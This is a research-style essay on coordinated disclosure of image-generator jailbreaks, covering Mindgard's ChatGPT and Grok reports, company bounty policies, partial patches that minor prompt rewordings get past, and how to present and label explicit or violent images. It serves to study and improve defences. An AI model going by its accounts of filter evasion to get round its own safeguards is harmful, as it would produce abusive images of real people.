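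Account bans could reduce the total more than either of these corrections. Suppose the company closes an account after 20 failed prompts. At a 3.27% success rate, each person would average about 0.7 successes before the ban, or about 135 in total for the 200 people, however long the gap stays open. This is nearly as good as a repair within 3 days. But some failed prompts return a harmless picture and don't look like violations, so the ban would come later in practice. People can also open new accounts or, like Storm-2139, use stolen ones.

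The same calculation can estimate the effect of an embargo. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) states that the firm found an earlier flaw on 1 January, reported it on 28 January and published on 19 February. With the starting values, the 22-day delay between the report and publication would have prevented about 720 successful prompts, if the flaw stayed open throughout and nobody else spread the method.

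Publication can also reduce harm, because it may lead to an earlier repair. Suppose that without a paper, 100 abusers find the method themselves and the failure goes unrepaired for 90 days, which gives about 290 successes. A paper that attracts 1,000 abusers but leads to a repair in 3 days would cut this to 98. If the repair took 30 days, there would be more than three times as many successes as without the paper. With the other inputs fixed, publication lowers the total only if it shortens the repair time by a larger factor than it increases the number of abusers.

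A researcher may be able to get a faster repair without attracting more abusers. The BBC asked OpenAI about Mindgard's ChatGPT jailbreak before the method was public. OpenAI's changes were incomplete, but it seems to have done more in response to the BBC's questions than to Mindgard's private report, and the questions did not reveal the method to abusers.

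## Whether companies accept reports and fix the failures

Coordinated disclosure only works if the company reads the report and can fix the fault. A researcher who finds an image jailbreak can't count on either, because many AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes and some fixes block little more than the exact prompt in the report.

### How many companies accept jailbreak reports

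Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the web, the main bug bounty platforms and the standard file where websites can list security contacts. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty programme, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an address.

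Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws. Piao and colleagues report that jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, but that means three of the 11 companies whose policies mention jailbreaks by name. Those three are about 1% of all the companies, and if one more of the 11 accepted jailbreak reports, the 27% would become 36%. The count for harmful output, a broader category that would include a prohibited picture, is slightly more reliable, with 10 policies accepting reports of it and 12 excluding them. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, in which someone copies the company's model, accepted reports of it. Piao and colleagues think this is because the company's own intellectual property is at risk.

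These figures are based on written policies, and what companies do can differ. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has fixed some AI flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them. A company with a welcoming policy may also ignore the reports it receives. The 36% figure overstates the problem for someone testing image generators, because much of the sample consists of data-analysis platforms, 68% of which had no reporting channel. Among companies that provide models, 8% had none. So a researcher can usually find a contact address for a large image company, but getting the company to treat the report as a fault to repair is harder.

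According to Piao and colleagues, Google justifies excluding jailbreaks by arguing that they affect only the user who tries them and that stopping them altogether may be impossible. Meta objects that the results can't be reproduced consistently. The first reason is weak for images, because a fake nude affects other people once the user shares it. The other two describe real difficulties, but they are better reasons for not paying a bounty than for not wanting the report. A company can reduce failures it can't eliminate, but only if it knows about them.

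Piao and colleagues recommend that companies handle content failures through separate safety channels rather than their bounty programmes, and that they track incoming reports better. This would be a change, because only 5% of the companies accepted reports about content problems such as toxicity and misinformation. Those problems made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents linked to companies in the sample, though the incident database relies heavily on news stories and so probably over-represents newsworthy failures.

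### Where a report about images goes

In its 2024 bug bounty rules, OpenAI described model safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and told researchers to report them through a feedback form. Researchers who found other flaws had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty still excludes most jailbreaks, with exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A method for making fake nudes of real people should meet the first condition, if OpenAI counts harm to people who aren't users. The second is harder to meet because few filter failures have a single fix. The programme also requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least half the time. OpenAI doesn't apply that rule to images, where it would be a bad fit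 because someone with a prompt that works one time in five can repeat it until it works.

OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it reports flaws to others. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict publication timeline. It also allows OpenAI to share a flaw with third parties, and in certain circumstances with the public, without the vendor's consent. Researchers reporting to OpenAI under the 2024 rules had no equivalent right.

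Google directs people to report failures through the product itself. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes trying the two routes available there. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several big developers. The first route, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, produced no acknowledgement. The second, a form for reporting illegal content, carried a notice that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method. A researcher may be able to flag one bad picture with a thumbs-down, but can't use it to explain that a whole family of requests gets past the filter, or how often.

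SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, excludes model problems from its bounty program and asks people to email them to its safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a text jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record that a company knew about a flaw could help someone sue it for negligence. That is plausible, but an understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a reply.

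Piao and colleagues put Microsoft among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports. It had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, and it publishes a table for rating the severity of AI flaws. But Google is also one of the nine, so Microsoft's place among them doesn't show whether it would accept a report of an image jailbreak. Midjourney and Stability AI have at least acted on some research, if *SurrogatePrompt* is right that later versions of their products had largely dealt with its prompts.

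The best existing template for image companies is Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, a different kind of harm. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to warn other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company was this open because the US government had just intervened over a reported jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. An image company could adopt the same terms without waiting for a government to intervene.

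### What happened to Mindgard's reports

Mindgard reported image jailbreaks to two companies in 2026, and the sequence is unusually well documented.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Mindgard finds a way to make nude images with ChatGPT, including fakes of real people |
| 28 January | It reports the method to OpenAI |
| 19 February | It publishes, with a reply from OpenAI that the problem is fixed |
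| May | It reports a second jailbreak, for violent and sexual pictures, and gets an automated reply |
| 12 June | It reports to SpaceXAI that the second jailbreak also works on Grok, and gets an automated reply |
| By 18 June | The BBC contacts OpenAI, which adds safeguards, but small changes to the prompt get past them |
| 22 June | Mindgard describes the second jailbreak publicly |
| 14 July | It publishes the Grok finding |

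OpenAI replied to the first report that "it should no longer be possible to generate these types of images", according to Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also said in a public statement that it had "moved quickly to fix a bug", although it had told bounty hunters that such problems weren't discrete bugs. By June, less than four months after the reply, Mindgard could show the BBC a new nude fake made by another route. OpenAI may well have closed the route in the report, but its reply was about the type of image, which could still be generated.

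The May report had a worse outcome. According to the BBC's story, republished by MyJoyOnline, the researchers saw signs of an attempt to block their prompt and easily got around it. The BBC understood that OpenAI was still adding measures when the story ran. A month later, Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reported that the firm was still waiting for a satisfactory fix and that a minor variation of the prompt still worked. Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added "a pretty simple classifier" without changing the model's underlying tendency.

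Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so an unrepaired flaw helps it advertise its services. Its account of the follow-up test also gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI made the prompt work less often. If the prompt used to work nine times in ten and now works one time in fifty, OpenAI has made progress, but Mindgard could still show the prompt working.

There are two possible reasons why OpenAI answered one report properly and the other with a form letter. The first report concerned fakes of real people, which is more serious, and Mindgard had also told OpenAI that it planned to publish, for which OpenAI thanked it. In both cases, the substantive reply came when publicity was close. Two cases from one firm are too little evidence to establish a rule, but a researcher loses nothing by putting a publication date in the first email.

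When a jailbreak works on several products, publishing it for one makes it public for all of them. SpaceXAI had ten days after Mindgard's report before the method became public. Mindgard didn't publish its Grok post until 32 days after the report, but it had already described the same method as a ChatGPT jailbreak on 22 June. Axios reports that the jailbreak still worked for Mindgard shortly before the July story, and that SpaceXAI didn't respond to a request for comment. Mindgard also writes that the prompt works on a variety of other models, but its post includes a reporting timeline only for Grok.

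Companies have responded to Mindgard's reports across all AI products better than these cases suggest. Mindgard's *Disclosures* lists 156 reported flaws, of which companies accepted 132 (85%) and patched 98 (63%). Many of the flaws are ordinary software bugs, though, and some reports are presumably too recent for a fix. Mindgard also counts a flaw as patched once it has a confirmed vendor fix. If it accepts a company's word as confirmation, the 98 may include the first ChatGPT report.

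### Shane Jones and DALL·E 3

An earlier dispute shows what can happen when the company that sells the product didn't make the model. In December 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, told his employer he had found a way around the safeguards in DALL·E 3, which Microsoft used in its own image tools. According to press reports at the time, Microsoft told him to take the problem to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and deleted it after Microsoft's legal department told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, and in March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

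OpenAI told reporters that it had investigated the method immediately and that the method did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said its own teams had found the same for its products, and that the man who reported it should have had his concerns tested through its internal channels before going public. In March, CNBC published a story about disturbing pictures from Microsoft's tool. Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts, but others that CNBC tried still produced violent scenes.

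The public record doesn't show who was right about the original method. Jones, OpenAI and Microsoft may have tested different versions, or disagreed about whether a disturbing picture that reaches the user counts as a bypass. An outside tester with the prompts and a written definition of a bypass could probably have answered the question in a day.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its maker or tell researchers which model they use and where to report. They see a need for this because 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws in their policies, but only 17% of other AI companies did. In this case, Microsoft said one of its senior product leaders did pass the report to OpenAI. Forwarding alone wouldn't have been enough, because Microsoft also ran its own filters and each company needed to check its own part of the product.

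These cases are a biased sample. If a company quietly repairs a flaw and thanks the researcher, no journalist writes about it.

### Why one repair is seldom enough

A prompt that gets past a filter has many close variants. As an invented example, suppose it contains ten words or phrases, each with five interchangeable versions. That gives about 9.8 million prompts that mean roughly the same thing, so a company that blocks only the reported one has barely changed anything. A repair that catches 99.9% of them still leaves almost 10,000. Someone picking variants at random would have a 9.5% chance of finding one of these within 100 tries, and an even chance after about 700. The better repair still helps, because most people would give up and the company could notice the rest, but a determined tester could still report that the jailbreak "works".

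NIST announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His argument adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite list of axioms captures all of mathematics. But the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find a prompt that gets through. A generator that fails on one prompt in ten and one that fails on one in a billion are both imperfect in Vassilev's sense, but only the second is much use to the public. Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and planning for quick recovery, until finding an exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

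Companies shouldn't use the impossibility of a perfect filter as an excuse to leave a known gap open. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks: blocking one class of request, which may take days, and making the model robust against all of them, which may never be finished. Researchers who report a failure normally ask the company to block that class of request.

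Mozilla's 0DIN programme keeps a collection of known jailbreaks for text models and runs it against new ones. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so 11 is a minimum, but the size of the drop still suggests that patching helps.

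The other way to close a gap is to make the filter stricter, but this also blocks more harmless pictures. In the invented example near the start, lowering the blocking score from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the share of harmless pictures blocked from 5% to 20%. On a service making a million harmless pictures a day, that would block another 150,000. The company can limit the damage by applying the lower score only to requests that resemble the reported attack. If those are 1% of requests, the increase falls to 1,500 pictures a day. But the company then needs a way to recognise those requests, which brings back the problem of the neighbours.

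Companies are sometimes willing to block harmless requests for the sake of safety. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic deliberately tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would sometimes do this. For gory or nude images, the harmless requests include medical illustration and much of art history. An image company also has less to gain from strict filters than a company trying to prevent cyberattacks.

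A filter can also learn to recognise the style of an attack and refuse anything written that way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in language models that may be an example. It tested eight open models on 264 prompts, first written plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% on average, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the rewritten prompts. These models may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The paper also mentions other possible explanations, including genuine robustness, judging errors and failure to understand the rewritten request. Refusing on style alone would be an easy repair for an image filter, but it would also block people who write long, elaborate prompts for innocent pictures.

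MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, says jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented, but their occurrence and consequences can be reduced". A company's reply to a report about an image filter should therefore include a failure rate, because failures are rarely fixed completely and researchers can test a claim such as "reduced from 30% to 2%".

### How to check a repair

Suppose a prompt has probability p of producing a prohibited picture on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that n tries in a row all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

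p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The last column of the table shows what the upper bound would mean for a user who tries 50 times.

| Tries, all blocked | Success rate could still be | Chance of a prohibited picture in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
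| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

A filter that blocks all 100 test attempts may therefore have a true failure rate of zero, but the rate may also be high enough that a patient abuser would probably succeed eventually. Five refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, so Axios's failed attempts on Grok don't refute Mindgard's findings.

The formula also assumes that every try is a fair sample of what the tester wants to measure. A hundred tries of one prompt limit the estimated failure rate for that prompt only. If the tester tries ten rewordings ten times each and the filter blocks everything, the sample still contains only ten rewordings, and up to 26% of all rewordings might get past the filter some of the time. Trying many rewordings once or twice each is usually better.

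Account history can also spoil the test. If the company treats an account more strictly after repeated violations, later refusals may be due to the tester's record and so be no evidence about the filter. The company could avoid this by lending the researcher a test account that isn't subject to the stricter treatment. Better still, it could run the test itself, since it can make 3,000 attempts, enough to lower the bound to 0.1%, without anyone outside the company seeing an image.

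A good check of a fix includes harmless requests written in the same style as the attack, because a product that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. The result may no longer hold once the company changes its model. OpenAI released a new image model in September 2026 with a safety system built on the previous one, plus some added safeguards. A weakness in the old system could have carried over, and a fix tuned to the old model's images could have stopped working, so a researcher with an open report should have tested again that week.

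### How long to wait when no repair is final

Software embargoes end naturally when the patch comes out. modzero, a security firm that copied its rules from Google's Project Zero, publishes after 90 days or once a patch is widely available, whichever is sooner. An image-filter failure may never be patched, so an embargo that lasts until the company fixes it may never end.

0DIN, a programme that acts as a go-between for researchers and companies, sets a deadline for publishing flaws in applications but not flaws in models. Under its terms, it pays the researcher, sends the company an overview of the flaw, and provides the full report on request. When the flaw is in an application, 0DIN allows the company up to 120 days, but if three attempts to reach the company over two weeks fail, it publishes within 30 days. When the flaw is in a model, 0DIN publishes once it decides, "in our sole discretion",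 that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. A researcher who has signed up must not disclose the flaw until then.

The DALL·E 3 jailbreak that 0DIN published after 152 days was one of three jailbreaks it lists as disclosed on 13 March 2025. It published the other two after 160 and 173 days. 0DIN rated all three as low severity, yet its current terms would give a shorter delay than these to the maker of an application that lets an attacker run malicious code. 0DIN published the three over three weeks, although they share a disclosure date, so its own publishing schedule probably accounts for part of the wait.

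0DIN also has a commercial reason not to publish reports quickly. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 796 hidden ones, and offers paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden ones. Those customers may well be defenders with a good use for the information. But the subscription is worth more the longer reports stay unpublished, and each new customer is another person or company that could leak them. Researchers get a modest share of this value. *Program Scope* puts the reward for getting past a model's guardrails at $500 to $1,000, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's weights.

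A more sensible embargo would depend on how much the company can still improve the filter before publication. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reported method works 30% of the time on the first day. This falls to 12% after a week, when the company has blocked the obvious prompts, to 4% after 45 days, when it has retrained a classifier, and to 3% after 90 days. The first 45 days of waiting lower the success rate by 26 percentage points, and the next 45 lower it by one. If retraining takes 80 days, the same reasoning supports a 90-day embargo. The researcher can't know these rates in advance but can ask the company when it plans to make each repair and retest after each one. If the company never answers, the researcher has no reason to expect an improvement, and waiting longer mostly keeps app makers and the public from learning about the failure.

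This reasoning applies to publishing the finding, but not to publishing a working prompt, which is useful to an abuser even if it succeeds only 3% of the time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make a similar distinction. They would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work at a high level once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. For most image failures, a deadline of 45 to 90 days for publishing the finding, with no automatic date for the prompts, seems about right. I would shorten that deadline if people are already exploiting the failure, since secrecy then protects very little.

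### One report for several companies

Mindgard's jailbreak and the earlier DALL·E 3 dispute each involved more than one company, but nobody was responsible for notifying all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do this. It would take reports all year, grade them by a published standard, notify every affected company at once under a limited embargo, and help the researcher publish afterwards. Participating companies would fund the bounties. The clearing house would be modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities between researchers and vendors since 1988.

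The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for sharing information about jailbreaks. This agreement among the largest developers does little for a small company whose image generator is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that the tool is at an early stage and depends on companies choosing to respond.

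CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and authorise publication. This has an obvious appeal for cyberattacks but seems excessive for images. A researcher who finds that a filter fails to block gore might reasonably object to needing an intelligence agency's permission to publish the finding.

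CNAS's grading scheme would also need changes. It scores how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it lasts through a long conversation, how dangerous the output is and how many people can get the method. Output that people can already get elsewhere scores low, so a fake nude would rate as minor because nudification sites exist. Anthropic's scale would have the same problem with images. A version for image generators should at least score whether the picture shows a real person and whether an ordinary user could make it on a phone.

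The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies that receive a working prompt. If 12 companies each have a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. The clearing house could reduce this risk by testing each company's product, sending the prompt only to companies whose products fail, and sending the others a general description. It would then hold the largest collection of working image jailbreaks, so it would need better security than most of the researchers who report to it. Companies would also have to let it test their products, and some currently forbid attempts to get around their filters.

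## Showing and describing sexual and violent images in research

A researcher who keeps an attack method private still has to decide what to do with the pictures it produced. The pictures can distress readers and the people who label images for the study, or humiliate a real person whose likeness they use, even if they don't reveal how to beat a filter. Jim Nightingale, who found Mindgard's ChatGPT jailbreak, said the images left him "shaken, and in tears", according to Graphic Online, although the adults they showed were AI-generated.

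### Seven ways to present a prohibited picture

| Option | What readers can check | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Nothing, so they must take the researcher's word | Nothing |
| Verbal description | Whether the picture, as described, would break the company's rules | Upsetting details, and sometimes a person's identity |
| Solid mask | The setting, the style and whatever lies outside the mask | A face, tattoo or background that identifies someone |
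| Blur or pixelation | The rough composition and colours | The outline of the scene, and sometimes a recoverable face |
| Cropped detail | One feature, such as a wound | That feature, without the context that might explain it |
| External link behind a warning | The whole picture | Everything, to anyone who clicks |
| Access for vetted researchers | The whole picture, but only if they qualify | Everything, to the people approved and to others if the files leak |

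Rando and colleagues chose external links, with separate ones in their appendix for violent, sexual and other disturbing pictures, so a reader can check the claim about violence without opening the sexual images. Linking to the pictures gave readers the strongest evidence of any option, but the researchers couldn't control who looked or who kept copies. Links to other people's websites are also a poor way to preserve evidence, and Imgur, the public hosting site they used, announced in 2023 that it would remove explicit images.

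Kharlapenko and colleagues masked the nudity in their figures and heavily blurred the violence and self-injury. This makes sense because a mask can cover a body neatly, while gore may be spread across a whole scene. But readers can't tell whether a mask covers nudity or a swimsuit, and the most important question in the study was whether a picture was explicit or only borderline. The team also printed examples of pictures that automated judges had flagged but people had not judged to be violations, which give readers some idea of what people counted as a violation.

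The BBC printed one redacted picture from Mindgard and described several others in words, including one of a man with a large head injury. It also quoted OpenAI's rule against "extreme gore", so readers could compare the descriptions with the rule. Its reporters had seen some of the originals, which is useful outside evidence that the pictures exist but little evidence of how often ChatGPT produced them.

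Malwarebytes wouldn't link even to Mindgard's redacted pictures, partly because they might distress people. That was reasonable for a news article, whose readers mostly wanted to know whether the product was safe. A scientific paper that reports a measured failure rate should give its readers more evidence.

Cropping is the option most likely to mislead. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a violent picture often counted as a success only if a red liquid looked like blood, which people judged partly from the objects around it. Cropping the picture to a close-up of the red stain removes those objects.

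For pictures of invented people, one masked or thoroughly blurred example with a plain description is usually enough for the paper itself. Sexual pictures of real people shouldn't appear in any form.

### When blur can be undone

The usual kind of blur, called Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. A pattern that repeats every d pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

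exp(−2π²σ²/d²)

After a Gaussian blur with a σ of 7 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 9% of its contrast. Someone who knows or guesses σ can multiply what remains by 11 and recover much of the detail. If σ is 14, the same pattern keeps about 0.006%, which is less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the detail is lost. But at that setting, a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels still keeps about 9%. A blur that hides a face in a small picture may therefore barely soften it in a large one, so researchers should choose σ according to the size of the face in the image.

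Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average colour. Nobody can calculate the original from the averages alone, but an outsider can pixelate candidate photos in the same way and look for a match. This is easiest when there are few candidates, for instance if someone made a fake from one of a woman's public profile photos. Neural networks can also learn to recognise blurred or pixelated faces that a person can't.

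A solid mask is safer if the researcher saves it into the image file. A black box in a PDF may be a separate object that a reader can delete, and cropping a picture in a PDF may hide the rest without removing it. The preprint server arXiv, where many attack papers first appear, also makes the source files of many papers public, so an unmasked original in the upload folder can go online too. The researcher should export a new masked copy without the old metadata or thumbnail, and upload only that copy.

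Covering the body completely in a sexual image doesn't protect a real person whose face is visible. Anyone who recognises her learns that a sexual picture of her exists, and some will doubt that it is fake. Someone can also fill in the covered part with an image editor, and the result would be invented, like the original, and just as humiliating. Covering only the face may not help if a tattoo, a workplace or the caption identifies her.

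The better precaution is to avoid making a nude image of a real person. A team testing whether a product will create nude fakes can often use an invented face instead, although that won't test a filter that works by recognising celebrities.

### How readers can check a count without the pictures

If a paper withholds its pictures, readers have to trust the researchers' count of successes. Some automated judges did so badly in the RISE tests that readers have good reason to be wary. Human labels are better, but they also need supporting information.

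Researchers can start by publishing their written criteria for judging success, including how they treated borderline cases. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote detailed criteria for their automated judge but gave the human labellers minimal guidance, with no detailed rubric or examples. Readers can therefore learn which criteria the automated judge was given, but not exactly how each labeller separated successes from failures.

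A paper should also report how well the labellers agreed. A common measure, called kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A bare statement that labellers "agreed 80% of the time" is hard to interpret, because chance agreement depends on how often each labeller calls a picture prohibited. If two labellers each call 20% of the pictures prohibited, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68), so 80% actual agreement gives a kappa of only 0.375. If each calls half the pictures prohibited, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

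In the RISE study, agreement between labellers (kappa) on DALL·E 3 images was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, a single person labelled 60 pictures from each run, so agreement could not be measured. Those rates deserve less weight than the ones for nudity.

All the labellers also belonged to the research team, which had an interest in finding successes. There is no sign that they inflated the count, and for nudity on the three main products their labels reduced the automated rate by a third to a half. An outside reviewer would still make the result more convincing, and wouldn't need to see every picture. If a team reports 60 successes and the reviewer checks 20 chosen at random and finds them all genuine, the reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than 6 of the 60 are mistakes. The reviewer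 has to choose the sample, because a team could pick out 20 genuine successes from a set with many mistakes.

Controlled access lets other researchers examine the images themselves. When the paper comes out, the team can publish a hash of each image file, so that anyone with access can tell if the team later adds, removes or edits a picture. Hashes conceal images better than they conceal short prompts, because nobody is likely to guess an entire image file exactly.

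The images should be kept in encrypted storage with no automatic backup to a personal cloud account. An archive that lets approved people view them remotely is safer than one that sends out copies, though a viewer can still photograph the screen. The team should log who views the images and set a date to delete them or review whether anyone still needs them. Illegal images need separate treatment because researchers may have no right to hold them.

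### Content warnings

Many papers with disturbing figures open with a warning. Psychologists have tested warnings fairly often, with discouraging results.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2022) combined 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to see a warning or not. The effects below are in standard deviations and come from the preprint. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the published version.

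| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding it | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding it | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.43 means the average person who saw a warning was more anxious beforehand than about two-thirds of those who didn't. The warnings had almost no effect on how people felt afterwards or on whether they looked.

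These studies only loosely resemble the experience of reading a paper. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* explains that Bridgland and colleagues included only warnings that the material might bring back memories or emotions from past experiences, and left out general ones such as film ratings. The typical warning in a paper that it contains explicit images is closer to a film rating. Most of the studies also tested Western adults in a single session, so they provide little evidence about repeated exposure.

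*A nervous wait* (2023) tested the screens that Instagram puts over sensitive pictures, which are closer to a blurred figure. In the first of three experiments, 263 people browsed a simulated feed for five minutes and could uncover any screened picture. They uncovered 71% of the screened pictures on average, and about 95% of participants uncovered at least one.

In the second experiment, nobody could uncover the pictures. Of 203 people, about half saw 20 blurred screens with warnings and the rest saw plain grey boxes. Anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations in the first group and hardly changed in the second. For a figure that readers can't uncover, a plain box may therefore cause less anxiety than a blur. The experiment can't show whether the blur or the warning text caused the anxiety, because the grey boxes had neither. In the third experiment, 220 people saw 20 disturbing pictures each,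 and those who saw a warning screen before each picture became about as upset as those who didn't.

People behave much the same outside the laboratory. In a study described in Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked at the material anyway, saying they were curious. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi's *To look or not to look* (2024) likewise found that Instagram's warning screens do not deter vulnerable people.

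A short warning is still worth including in a paper, although it doesn't make an unnecessary picture acceptable. It helps the minority who would rather not look, as well as anyone reading in an open office. Bridgland still uses warnings in class but tells students that the warnings won't change how the material makes them feel. The most useful warning describes what the pictures show and lists their pages, so that a reader can skip them and still follow the argument.

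### Blur and greyscale for people who label pictures

Readers can skip the pictures, but someone has to look at them before a paper can report a success rate. Most of the evidence on protecting the people who do this comes from studies of content moderators, who check what users post on social media.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested six versions of a labelling screen. They planned for about 100 online workers on each version, and each worker labelled nine pictures, a third of them harmless. Accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower with a fixed blur of σ = 7 than with no blur, and 27 points lower at σ = 14. Workers who could unblur a small area by moving the mouse over it were as accurate as those who saw unblurred pictures. Das and colleagues concluded that adjustable blur could reduce the emotional impact without loss of accuracy or speed. Workers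 with a slider to control the blur reported more positive feelings than those who saw unblurred pictures, but workers with a fixed blur did not.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, studied working moderators at Google who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for two more. Greyscale increased the moderators' positive feelings, while blur reduced those feelings and frustrated the moderators. The study found no change in negative feelings with either, but it was probably too small to detect a modest effect. Because the altered images always came second, other changes during the month could also have affected the results.

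*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, which found no benefit from blurring pictures or showing them in greyscale. In the first, 309 people were randomly assigned to do a simulated moderation job with greyscale, blurred or unaltered pictures. Twenty-four of the 32 pictures were disturbing, and the blur was light enough for people to recognise what they showed. Neither blur nor greyscale reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories of the pictures. In the second, 365 people could choose the format. They chose blur 14% of the time and greyscale 16%, and the altered pictures again had no benefit. Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined the missing details.

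A smaller study, *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), had a more encouraging result. Blurring only part of a picture reduced negative feelings by about 26%, and 103 participants (96%) could still interpret it, though they relied mostly on the parts that weren't blurred. Partial blurring would suit a reader who needs only the general idea, but a labeller usually has to inspect the blurred part.

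The best-supported choice for a research team is to blur images and let labellers remove the blur themselves, because this preserves accuracy and may improve labellers' mood. Greyscale is reasonable for nudity but poor for gore, because labellers may need to tell blood from other liquids.

Showing fewer pictures to fewer people protects labelers more reliably. If three people label all 1,300 pictures in a set, there are 3,900 viewings in total. If two people label everything and a third sees only the 20% on which they disagree, the total falls to 2,860. The team can still calculate agreement from the first two sets of labels.

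### Consent, limits and support

Much of the early guidance on harmful research material concerned text. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane, Vidgen and Derczynski, 2022) distinguishes researchers who seek out harmful material from those who come across it while studying something else. It also separates harm to the people represented in the data from harm to those who handle it and those who read about it, and proposes a form called HarmCheck for recording these risks. The same approach applies to images, but images are harder to avoid because readers take them in at a glance, while they can stop reading partway through a sentence.

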